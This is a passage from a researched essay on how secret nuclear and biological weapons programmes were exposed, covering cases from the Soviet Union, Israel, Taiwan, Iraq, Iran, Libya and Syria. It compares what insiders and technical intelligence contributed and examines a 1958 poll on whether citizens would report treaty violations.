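The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. It does not give the earlier estimate or say whether the comparison concerns staff, laboratories or money, so the figure is best treated as a rough measure of how surprised the agencies were. Davis disputes that the agencies had known nothing. They gained a witness who could explain what the buildings were for and how they fitted together.

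Few people in the West had heard of Pasechnik, so British officials compared his account with the intelligence they already had before accepting all of it. They also brought in the Americans early. His evidence was strongest for Biopreparat, where he had run one of the main institutes and dealt with others. He had far less direct knowledge of the military laboratories.

The British government kept his identity secret for more than three years. Urban named and interviewed him in *The Spectator* on 23 January 1993, and wrote that the British press had never mentioned his name before. Zilinskas dates the first public naming to a British newspaper article of 1994, which is too late.

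### The Kremlin's reply

President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta about five weeks after the defection and did not raise the subject. Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal and were already preparing for questions. Their discussions survive in papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translations of some of them.

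In December 1989 senior officials decided to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a slightly more open draft to fifteen people. It proposed telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Five days later Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. A deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the passage the next day, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members complained that he had had no right to circulate the draft.

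The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, sent Gorbachev a letter giving a selective account of the programme. Hoffman says Gorbachev's role before this letter is unclear. Gorbachev probably knew a good deal already, because the Politburo had been discussing the programme since November 1986, and Zilinskas reports that Gorbachev approved a secret decree to scale it back in 1987.

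Ken Alibek, then Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov and first deputy director of Biopreparat, brought the Foreign Ministry a written denial for the British and American governments. According to the University of Maryland slides, Karpov told him, "I know who you are, and I know what you do", and added that he knew nothing in the denial was true. Alibek later called the document a lie from beginning to end. At least two officials involved in answering the protest therefore knew the denial was false, and neither told the British or the Americans at the time.

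US Secretary of State James Baker gave Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze a paper on the programme as they drove to a monastery outside Moscow with only their interpreters. Baker gave him another in July. Shevardnadze's prepared answer, dated 1 August, included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to an unpleasant episode that might have made Baker doubt his honesty.

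Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Bush, the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher or their officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme. They did so privately, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev while he was losing control of eastern Europe and facing food shortages and hardliners at home. Their caution was understandable, but it meant that two foreign governments with many other things to discuss with Moscow decided how to use Pasechnik's evidence. The convention offered no better recipient, because it directed members' complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

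How much the protests achieved is unclear. Three years before Pasechnik left, the Politburo had discussed destroying its weapon stocks while keeping the rest of the programme, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors. The destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, Alibek calls the American and British pressure "a kind of starting point" for dismantling the programme. The timing fits his account, but money was also running short, so Pasechnik may have sped up a retreat that had already begun.

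### Inspections and a second witness

In January 1991 a small British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes. The governments had chosen sites that Pasechnik knew well. They had spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the staff time to remove evidence and rehearse explanations. The visitors could not use video cameras, and their hosts took any photographs for them.

At Obolensk, south of Moscow, Davis entered a steel chamber where the lights supposedly did not work. When a colleague handed him a small torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and held it for several minutes. Davis then saw that the inside of the heavy door was badly dented, as if by explosions set off to test how germs spread. His hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit. At Vector, technical staff admitted they were studying smallpox, and senior officials promptly contradicted them.

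The team came home more suspicious, but without proof that would convince a determined sceptic. Pasechnik's information made the visits far more useful. Inspectors who did not know what a room had been used for might have accepted the story about the hammer.

The Soviet side insisted on visiting American sites in return, and Alibek joined its delegation in December 1991. He had expected to find a secret American programme but found abandoned buildings, and he knew that Soviet intelligence had no other sites to suggest. He recalls that a general warned subordinates in the group that they would lose their jobs if they found no evidence of an American programme. Alibek reported that there was none, resigned from the army in January 1992, and defected to the United States later that year.

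Ken Alibek's senior post gave him a broader view of Biopreparat than Pasechnik had, and he could confirm that the organisation had deceived the inspectors in January 1991. He also described the military stocks, which he said had included about 20 tons each of plague and smallpox. The two men's accounts supported each other on many points. They had worked in the same organisation and could have shared some of its mistaken beliefs, but they had held different jobs and left at different times.

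Alibek was less reliable on matters further from his own work. He assumed the weapons would have been aimed at large American cities such as New York and Chicago, but Leitenberg concludes that the Soviet bombers equipped to spread germs could reach no part of the continental United States except Alaska, and that Europe and China were the likely targets. Leitenberg also found no evidence of a finished germ warhead for an intercontinental missile, although other writers had reported one. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet Union began work on such a warhead in the 1970s but never completed it, and Alibek did not mention one in his debriefings.

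### Yeltsin's admission and the closed laboratories

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, was more forthcoming than Gorbachev. He told British officials while passing through Britain in early 1992 that he had discovered the programme was continuing and would try to close it. In April he publicly acknowledged that the programme had broken the treaty for about twenty years, and ordered it to stop. He promised to dismiss the men who had run it but never did.

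Another defector from Pasechnik's old institute soon told the British and Americans that some of the work was still going on. In August their foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart. The letter, which Urban obtained, referred to work on the industrial production of a plague strain that could resist 16 antibiotics. The Russian deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, told Urban that his ministry did not know what was happening inside Biopreparat. When it asked, he said, "they say 'no'. So what can we do?"

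The three governments reached an agreement in Moscow in September 1992, which began the trilateral process. In the joint statement, Russia said that it had ended offensive research, closed its testing site and halved the staff of its military biological programmes. It agreed to an inquiry at the institute in St Petersburg, formerly Leningrad. The United States announced that later visits to military sites would include "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping". The Federation of American Scientists has published both the joint statement and the American announcement.

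The inquiry took place that November. The Russian academics who were supposed to conduct it mostly watched while the foreign observers asked the questions. The academics then reported that nothing improper was going on. When Urban, a foreign journalist, visited in December, the institute's director told him that it had never been directly involved in making biological weapons, even though Moscow had already admitted that it had. Another scientist at the institute whispered to Urban not to believe the director.

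Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, lists visits to four Russian facilities under the agreement, in October 1993 and January 1994. An answer in Hansard (1994) lists five, all non-military. The higher count apparently includes the first visit, in November 1992. Russian teams visited three American sites and one British site in early 1994. The Western visitors found large production halls, test chambers and space for filling weapons, which supported the defectors' accounts of the years after 1975.

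They never reached the military laboratories. According to the University of Maryland slides, Russian negotiators insisted on settling definitions and "rules of the road" before any such visit, and also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The talks ended in 1996. By then the principle of equal visits had also drawn opposition in the United States. Pfizer had admitted the Russians to two of its sites only after Vice President Al Gore intervened, and the drug industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft verification system for the convention.

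Foreigners had much better access to the former Biopreparat plants than to the military laboratories. American and European programmes paid to convert many of the plants to civilian work, and the programmes' staff could see what the plants were doing. But in 2014 Leitenberg reported that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, who could not tell whether any weapons work continued there. Meanwhile, Russian officials had gone back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

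Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that what outsiders know comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. None of the officers and officials who ran the programme had spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Anyone in Russia who corrected them would take a serious risk, because disclosing information about the old programme has become a crime there, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

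## Whether insiders or technical intelligence exposed covert programmes first

In most known cases, intelligence agencies or inspectors found the first sign of a covert programme, and insiders more often explained its purpose or supplied evidence that its government could not deny. The British, for example, already suspected that the Soviet biological programme existed when Pasechnik defected.

Who exposed a programme therefore depends on what counts as exposure, so the table below lists three contributions separately. The *first sign* is the earliest information known to have reached a foreign government, inspectors or the public that a programme or facility existed, even if nobody acted on it. *Scale or purpose* means information that established how big the programme was or that it was for weapons. *Proof* means evidence that its holders could show to others, such as photographs, samples,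 documents or an admission.

"Insider" covers whistleblowers, defectors and recruited spies, since all of them know the activity from their own work. A person who only heard about it counts as an outsider. Technical intelligence covers satellites, spy planes, intercepted signals and sampling. The table notes where accounts conflict. The years are approximate and run from the start date given with each case.

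| Case and start | First sign | Scale or purpose | Proof | Years to first sign / to proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Dimona reactor (1955) | Spy-plane photographs (1958), by one account; otherwise an outsider's hearsay (1960) | A visiting engineer, photographs and other intelligence (1960) | Photographs; French admission (1960) | 3–5 / 5 |
| Israel, nuclear arsenal (1955) | US intelligence (1960) | Insider: Vanunu (1986) | Insider: Vanunu's photographs | 5 / 31 |
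| South Africa, nuclear test site (1974) | Soviet satellite (1977) | Soviet and American satellites | The government's own disclosure (1993) | 3 / 19 |
| Taiwan, nuclear (1966) | US intelligence (1966) | US intelligence, then insider: Chang | Insider: Chang (1988) | under 1 / 22 |
| Iraq, nuclear (about 1982) | Suspicious purchases abroad | A defector and inspectors (1991) | Inspectors: equipment and documents (1991) | under 9 / 9 |
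| Iraq, biological (1985) | Western intelligence, before the 1991 war | Inspectors: growth media (1995) | Iraq's admissions, before and after Hussein Kamel's defection (1995) | up to 5 / 10 |
| North Korea, plutonium (about 1980) | US satellites (early 1980s) | Inspectors' samples (1992) | The same samples | a few / 12 |
| Iran, Natanz (1985) | Disputed: US intelligence or an exile group (2002) | Satellite pictures, then inspectors | Inspectors (2003) | 17 / 18 |
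| Iran, Fordow (about 2006) | Western intelligence, source undisclosed | The same | Iran's own letter (2009) | under 3 / 3 |
| Libya, centrifuges (1995) | Spies inside the Khan network (about 2000) | The same | Seized cargo; Libya's admission (2003) | 5 / 8 |
| Syria, reactor (about 2001) | US and Israeli intelligence | Photographs from inside (2007), reportedly stolen | The photographs; inspectors' samples (2008) | up to 6 / 7 |
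| Soviet Union, biological (1971) | Anthrax outbreak (1979) | Insider: Pasechnik (1989) | Russian admission (1992) | 8 / 21 |
| Soviet Union, "Novichok" nerve agents (early 1970s) | Insider: Mirzayanov, in public (1992) | The same | Russia prosecuted him for revealing secrets | about 20 / unclear |

An insider clearly gave the first sign in two of the thirteen cases, Libya and the Soviet nerve agents, though foreign agencies may have known about the nerve agents before the chemist Vil Mirzayanov published. Insiders helped establish a programme's scale or purpose in six cases. Because these are well-known cases rather than a random sample, they illustrate how exposure happens but can't show how often each method works.

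*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) comes closest to a published count. It covers Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq, the four states where the IAEA investigated suspected sites that proved to be secret nuclear facilities. In the first three, the agency began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence services. In Iraq, it was using special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. Its ordinary powers did not start any of the four investigations. However, the count does not show how the intelligence services got their information. A tip from the CIA might rest on a satellite picture, an intercepted call or a spy, and the IAEA may not be told which.

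### Dimona: clues that nobody put together

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, launched the nuclear project in 1955. Israel signed a reactor contract with France in October 1957 and had begun digging near Dimona by 1958. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the first known American report of the reactor to late July 1960. An employee of an American company that had installed a small research reactor in Israel told US embassy officials that the French were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. He had heard this from the director of an Israeli oil company. Neither man is known to have worked on the project, and both were wrong about the reactor's purpose, but the tip started a search.

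Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, learned more that November as a guest of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. His hosts were careful about what they told him, but one person distressed his guide by mentioning that a planned laboratory would work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg also noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects needed. He told American officials on 1 December that the reactor could make plutonium for weapons. A week later, a US intelligence estimate concluded that this was at least one of the reactor's major purposes. American analysts also had photographs and other intelligence, and because much of the estimate is still secret, outsiders cannot tell how much Gomberg added.

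U-2 spy-plane photographs may have revealed the site two years earlier. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, later said that his colleagues had judged the excavations a "probable" nuclear site from pictures taken in 1958, and that their director had shown the pictures to President Eisenhower, who did not react. Cohen and Burr leave open how useful the pictures were and who else saw them.

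American officials had other clues. In April 1958 the chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission told an embassy official about plans for an "experimental" reactor, and analysts assumed he meant the small American one. In June 1959 Norway's Foreign Ministry told an American official that it had agreed to sell Israel heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. A memo about the sale did not get past the middle levels of the State Department and the US Atomic Energy Commission until December 1960. An official post-mortem concluded that the government could have understood the project at least a year earlier if it had interpreted its information properly.

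Another vague tip might have been lost in the same way. A Dimona engineer who said "we are building a plant to extract plutonium" would have been much harder to misunderstand. Timing also mattered. Cohen and Burr argue that the project might not have survived if it had been discovered a year or two earlier, when American pressure on France and Norway could have cut off its suppliers.

Finding the reactor also left open the most important question, which was whether Dimona would have a reprocessing plant. A reactor produces plutonium inside its used fuel, and a separate reprocessing plant has to extract it before anyone can make a bomb. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a newly declassified report from December 1960 that correctly said Dimona would have such a plant. Every later American intelligence report that Burr and Cohen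 know of treated the question as unresolved until the late 1960s. Israel had put the plant underground, where it could not be photographed from outside. The public first saw pictures of the inside in 1986, from Vanunu.

### Taiwan: a spy who was not first

Taiwan is one of the clearest cases of an insider helping to end a programme, but he did not reveal that it existed. In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) summarised a New York Times report that Washington had learned of a secret plutonium plant from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, an informant who had vanished from Taiwan in January. That may be true of the plant, but American officials had by then known about Taiwan's nuclear ambitions for more than twenty years. *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, published by Thinking Taiwan, dates the first sign of their awareness in declassified documents to June 1966, the year Taiwan started the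 project.

Washington had also acted on what it knew. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, the State Department commissioned a CIA estimate after President Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972. Months after the CIA finished it, evidence emerged that Taiwan was trying to buy reprocessing technology. Under American pressure, senior Taiwanese officials promised to keep the programme peaceful. According to another National Security Archive collection, the US embassy still thought in 1978 that Taiwan was keeping its weapons "option open".

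American officials could not easily disprove Taiwan's claim that its research was civilian. Chang could help them disprove it because he was a senior engineer at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, where he had led work on computer codes that simulated nuclear explosions. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, based partly on a CNN interview with Chang, describes how the CIA recruited him. In 1969 or 1970, while Chang was training in Tennessee, a man who said he was in the nuclear power business phoned him and offered him lunch. Chang declined, and learned only years later that the caller was from the CIA. The agency tried again in 1980, when he was visiting the United States, and gave him a lie-detector test to check that he was not a double agent. He became a regular informant in 1984.

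For four years Chang met a CIA officer every few months in safe houses around Taipei. He confirmed or corrected what the agency had heard elsewhere, described recent projects and photographed secret documents. He says he feared that a Taiwanese bomb would provoke a Chinese attack, and that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster made him more determined to stop the programme. In January 1988 the CIA took him, his wife and their three children to the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and the Americans used the change of leader to press his successor. Over the following months American specialists dismantled a plutonium separation plant and oversaw the removal of heavy water and used reactor fuel.

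David Albright, who has written a history of the programme, says that Chang gave Washington "heavy evidence that Taiwan couldn't deny". This makes a strong case for the value of an insider but a weaker one for societal verification, because Chang told a foreign intelligence service, not an international authority, and only after the service had approached him more than once. A reporting office that waited for volunteers might never have heard from him. His evidence was also more useful because Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence. If a scientist in a hostile country had supplied the same documents, Washington could have published them but would have had much less power to close the laboratory.

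Another Taiwanese insider had some success without exposing anything. In 1967 the physicist Ta-you Wu, science adviser to President Chiang Kai-shek, persuaded him not to pursue a Defence Ministry plan to acquire the means to produce plutonium. Some in the military later called Wu a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. Lists of exposures omit cases like this, although stopping a weapons programme at the planning stage is better than exposing it twenty years later.

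### Iraq: inspectors, a defector and a son-in-law

Before the 1991 Gulf War, both inspectors and intelligence agencies badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to ones the IAEA inspected. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the states that negotiated the IAEA's standard inspection rules around 1970 had partly assumed that national intelligence services would find any secret plants, but in Iraq those services did not. In a study held in a Wilson Center collection, the CIA found "no hard evidence" that Iraq intended to build a nuclear weapon, although it thought that seeking one would fit the country's regional ambitions.

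Iraq's defeat gave inspectors far wider access than the IAEA normally had. An Iraqi engineer who defected after the war told American officials about calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. In June 1991 inspectors photographed calutron parts on lorries as the Iraqis tried to drive them away, and soldiers fired warning shots. That September they found documents on bomb design. The defector and the war both deserve credit, because the defector told the inspectors what to look for and the war gave them the right to chase the lorries.

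On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for use as weapons, but it still denied having filled any weapons with them. UN inspectors had spent months investigating its purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, but Iraq had imported nearly 40 tons, many years' supply, and could not account for about 17 of them. Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons industries, is often credited with exposing the biological weapons, but he defected to Jordan in August 1995, five weeks after the admission.

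Within days of the defection, the Iraqi government said that Kamel had hidden information from the inspectors. It led them to his chicken farm, where they found more than half a million pages of documents on weapons programmes. The government now admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also disclosed a 1990 plan to make a bomb quickly with uranium from a reactor under IAEA safeguards. Bombing in the war had destroyed equipment that the plan needed.

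Most of this came out before UN inspectors interviewed Kamel on 22 August, apparently because the government wanted to confess first. His defection therefore did a great deal to expose the programme, but largely because Baghdad feared what he might say. Lewis Bohn and Leo Szilard had hoped that the threat of informants would deter governments from cheating, but in Iraq the threat came too late for that and instead led to a confession.

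US Vice President Dick Cheney cited the case in August 2002 as evidence that the United States had often learned more from defections than from inspections. The order of events does not support such a sharp contrast. The inspectors' accounting had already forced Iraq to admit to an offensive programme, and by August 1995 they knew enough to recognise the importance of the new documents. Kamel also told them that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons on his orders in 1991. This claim turned out to be substantially right, but the governments that later used his defection to argue for war gave it much less attention.

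### Iran: who found Natanz?

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Some analysts argue that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about the site, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds their argument compelling. It therefore disagrees with the many accounts that begin the history of Iran's exposure with the press conference, which make the case look like a success for informants inside the country.

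The exiles attributed their information to a network of sources in Iran, while some journalists have reported that it came from Israeli intelligence. The group may have heard about the site from an employee at Natanz, from a foreign agency that wanted to publicise a satellite discovery without admitting to it, or from both. The group misidentified the site as a plant for making reactor fuel. That December, American analysts used commercial satellite pictures to identify it as a centrifuge plant. Inspectors who visited in February 2003 saw a pilot plant under construction and underground halls meant for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Under the coding rule, the exiles get credit for making the site public, but their claim to have provided the first sign of it is disputed.

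Iran itself disclosed its next enrichment plant, Fordow, in a letter to the IAEA in September 2009, shortly before Western leaders announced its discovery. It reportedly did so because it had learned that their intelligence services already knew about the plant. The services did not reveal how they had found it, but later reporting shows that the CIA had Iranian defectors it could have asked. The CIA began a programme called "the Brain Drain" in 2005 to persuade Iranian officials to defect, and a "handful" had done so by 2007, according to a Los Angeles Times report quoted in The New Republic's *What Did The Iranian Defectors Say?*.

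A 2026 *New Yorker* investigation described a recruited scientist who had access to Natanz. The CIA had planned to bring him to the United States but then asked its officer to send him back into Iran, according to a summary in Hvylya's *CIA defectors enable Stuxnet, the Iran deal and the 2025 air strikes*. Gary Samore, a former Obama administration official who worked on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, told the magazine that negotiators were confident the agreement covered all of Iran's enrichment. They had intelligence as detailed as facility blueprints, though he could not trace any piece of it to a particular defector.

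These scientists were not always volunteers. Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists* quotes a passage in which Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer, says the Pentagon had suggested sending commandos to kill key scientists. In his paraphrase, the CIA proposed questioning them first, and "if they say no, then you can kill them". Information obtained this way may be accurate, and it is evidence of what insiders know, but it is very little help in estimating how many would report a violation freely.

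### Samples, satellites and suppliers

Inspectors in North Korea found evidence of undeclared plutonium without an informant. American satellites had watched the reactor at Yongbyon since the early 1980s. When North Korea let IAEA inspectors in in 1992, it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Radioactive materials decay at known rates, so inspectors could estimate from samples of plutonium and waste when the separation had taken place. The samples pointed to several occasions, and therefore to more plutonium than North Korea had declared, but they could not show how much more. The United States then told the agency about undeclared sites that might hold the missing waste, but North Korea refused to let inspectors examine them properly.

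In the summer of 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed South African preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, an American satellite confirmed it, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon the site. Technical intelligence appears to have supplied the first sign of the preparations and shown their purpose without help from insiders. But the Soviet Union also had a spy in the South African navy, Dieter Gerhardt, who was not caught until 1983, and it is uncertain what he had told Moscow about nuclear matters before the satellite passed over. The pictures did not show whether South Africa had a bomb to test. In an analysis in the Wilson Center collection, the CIA thought South Africa had probably been preparing a series of tests but found no "clear" ability to produce highly enriched uranium. South African officials later said they had intended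 to begin with a device containing no enriched uranium, because they had not yet made enough.

Libya's secret nuclear programme was exposed through its suppliers. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had helped Pakistan build its bomb, ran a network that sold centrifuges and their designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The CIA and British intelligence spent years infiltrating it. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who oversaw the production of centrifuge parts at a Malaysian factory, has said he tipped off the CIA about a shipment to Libya. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted the ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and removed the parts. Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons, and in December it announced it would give them up.

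No Libyan scientist had to risk speaking out. A state that has to buy equipment abroad gives foreign engineers, salesmen and shippers a chance to notice a covert programme, and most of them live beyond the reach of its police. Suppliers are therefore more promising sources than weapons scientists in a dictatorship, at least until the state can make the equipment itself.

Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour is the hardest case to classify. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and the following April the United States released photographs taken inside it during construction, which showed parts of a reactor much like North Korea's. Israeli agents had reportedly copied the photographs from the computer of a senior Syrian nuclear official. Someone with access to the site had taken them, but nobody there had chosen to disclose them, so this was theft rather than reporting by an insider.

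The IAEA learned of the reactor from Western governments only after Israel had destroyed it. Inspectors found uranium particles at the site in 2008, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Syria's purchases of large amounts of barite, a dense mineral that can block radiation, also pointed to a reactor. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

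Even if governments already knew about these places, the IAEA's work was useful, because an accusation that rests entirely on one government's secret intelligence is easy for others to dismiss. Inspectors turned such tips into findings that other countries could accept. A citizen's report would need to be confirmed in the same way, especially if its author had to remain anonymous.

### What is missing from the record

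Any table of covert programmes omits those that were never detected, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets have survived. States often want a bomb for deterrence or prestige, and both require others to know about it. New leaders and changed circumstances have also led governments in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya to reveal old programmes, to varying degrees.

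These reasons are fairly good for finished nuclear arsenals, although Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs. They are much weaker for research that never produced a bomb, and for biological weapons, which bring a state little prestige. Even in countries that have accepted the IAEA's wider inspection rules, a clean record can mean that the agency has not finished looking. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of 132 such countries for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

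Undiscovered programmes are unlikely to resemble the known ones. A satellite can photograph a reactor or a large enrichment plant, but a dozen people working on a pathogen in an ordinary laboratory may leave nothing visible. If nobody in the laboratory talks, both the programme and the insiders' failure to report it stay out of the record. The known cases therefore probably make both insiders and technical intelligence look more effective than they are, and they are least informative about small programmes, for which people are the only likely source.

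Intelligence agencies also conceal how they learn things. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* suggests that the US military probably knew about new Chinese missile silos long before private analysts published pictures of them, and may have kept quiet to protect its sources and methods. Agencies have a stronger reason to hide a human source, who could be killed if exposed. Suppose that spies exposed ten programmes and satellites exposed another ten, and that governments later acknowledged the role of satellites in eight cases but of spies in only three. Historians would credit satellites with eight discoveries and spies with three, even though each had made ten.

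Fame, by contrast, tends to exaggerate the role of insiders. Defectors give interviews and write memoirs, and one brave scientist is easier to remember than analysts comparing import records. This may be why newspapers credited Chang with a discovery that American officials had largely made before him, and why Kamel is better known than the growth medium evidence. Nobody knows enough to say whether fame or secrecy distorts the record more.

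Recruitment also affects the order of events, because the CIA approached Chang and the Iranian scientists when it was already interested in their countries' programmes. A recruited spy will nearly always appear second in the table, however much he knew and however early. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* argues that outside analysts tend to study countries already under suspicion, so the same is true of them. The scarcity of insiders in the "first sign" column is therefore only weak evidence against Rotblat's idea. Most of these insiders had no safe office to report to before a foreign agency found them, and his scheme would have provided one.

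The table also has few examples of a state keeping some finished weapons after promising to destroy them all, the violation that worried Rotblat most. Almost every case involves building or producing something. The US National Academies judged in 2005 that human sources, such as a leak by someone who knows about it, are the surest way to locate a hidden store of nuclear weapons or material. Intercepting messages would offer few chances to find one, because guarding a store takes few people and little activity. The closest example is South Africa, where satellites had found the test site but the world learned of the six finished bombs only when the government disclosed them.

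## Why insiders speak or stay silent

If a government hides a few finished bombs, the only people able to report them may be the officials, drivers and guards who look after them. Rotblat believed that enough people in such positions would speak. His main evidence was a March 1958 opinion poll that William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, designed for Melman's book on inspection. George Gallup's polling institute and its partners did the interviews in five countries, and the newspaper *Yomiuri* did them in Japan.

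### The 1958 poll

Interviewers asked 3,629 people whether they would favour a worldwide organisation that made sure, by regular inspections, that no nation made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles. They also asked whether people would favour making it each person's duty to report secret attempts to make these weapons. Finally, they asked whether people who knew that someone in their own country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons would tell the organisation's office in that country.

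| Country | People asked | Favour inspection (%) | Favour a duty to report (%) | Would report (%) | Yes to all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 56 |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 | 44 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 | 57 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 | 71 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 | 72 |

Evan expected support to shrink as each question involved a greater commitment. In the United States it grew, and more Americans were willing to report to the organisation than wanted it to exist. Their comments help explain this. Opponents of inspection often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while people who would report violations talked about obeying the law.

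To find out what the answers meant, Evan put the same questions to two groups in New York: 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had long campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, and 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation. 84 per cent of the Federation members said they would report a violation, but so did 59 per cent of the Legionnaires, a higher share than among the British public.

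The survey probably overstates how many Legionnaires were ready to inform on the US Army. Portnoy points out that the question was about "someone" making weapons, and nobody knows how many respondents took this to include their own government. A respondent who pictured a criminal gang or foreign agents could say yes without feeling a conflict of loyalty.

In the poll, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would report a violation, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. Rotblat put the most emphasis on this difference and called scientists and engineers the key group for citizen reporting. But the poll included only 51 of them across all six countries. About 43 said they would report a violation, and if eight of those had said no, the gap would have disappeared.

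In a simple random sample, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty, so the gap may well be real, though it may have more to do with country than with profession. The comparison in Melman's book pools all six countries, and the British, who made up more than a quarter of the sample, lowered the average. Without them, about 76 per cent of all respondents said they would report. If few of the 51 were British, about half the gap disappears, but the book doesn't give their nationalities. It also doesn't include information on whether any of them did secret work.

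Rotblat also wrote that men and women had answered alike and that the samples matched each population by sex and age. That was roughly true of the United States and Britain. In India only 61 of 250 respondents were women, and 44 per cent of them said they would report a violation, compared with 69 per cent of the men. In Japan 43 per cent of the sample were college graduates. The pollsters could not work in the Soviet Union or its allies, and Rotblat wanted the survey repeated there. A 1964 survey in Norway, which Portnoy cites, also found overwhelming support, but Norway was also a democracy.

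### What people say and what they do

Evan thought the answers might not predict behaviour, because people tend to act on opinions that are strong and important to them, and opinions on such an unfamiliar question might be neither. But he also read the answers as a sign of commitment to peace, and concluded that people in the six countries would probably comply with a duty to report. He thought support might even grow once the duty was law. Melman assumed, without giving a reason for the figure, that only half of those who said yes would act. He thought they would still be a source of "massive support".

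Experiments suggest that the true discount could be much larger. In one, researchers asked 149 people to do something unethical, and 77 per cent complied, 14 per cent refused, and 9 per cent reported the request to a higher authority. When the researchers asked 138 other people what they would do in that situation, only 4 per cent expected to comply.

Reporting was more common in an experiment by Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in which students played employees and managers. Managers could keep money meant for charity, and employees could report them, though reporting cost both players money. Of the 111 managers, 88 kept the money, and employees reported 33 of those 88 (37.5%).

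Neither experiment shows how often staff at a weapons laboratory would report a violation. No participant faced prison or had sworn an oath of secrecy, so a real insider has more reason to keep quiet. A real insider may also have months to think, and may care far more about a hidden bomb than a student does about a donation.

Managers choose whom to hire at a weapons laboratory, so its staff aren't a random sample of the public either. Bartuli and colleagues found that a personality scale called Honesty-Humility helped distinguish employees who reported from those who stayed silent. If that holds in real workplaces, a government could screen for people who will keep a secret. But in the experiment with 149 people, those who obeyed, refused and reported didn't differ significantly in personality, so such screening might not work very well.

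### Loyalty to mankind

Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) treat whistleblowing as a conflict between fairness and loyalty, and predict that people will report more when norms of fairness are stronger than norms of loyalty. Rotblat wanted to show that reporting a hidden nuclear bomb is itself a loyal act, so the two need not conflict.

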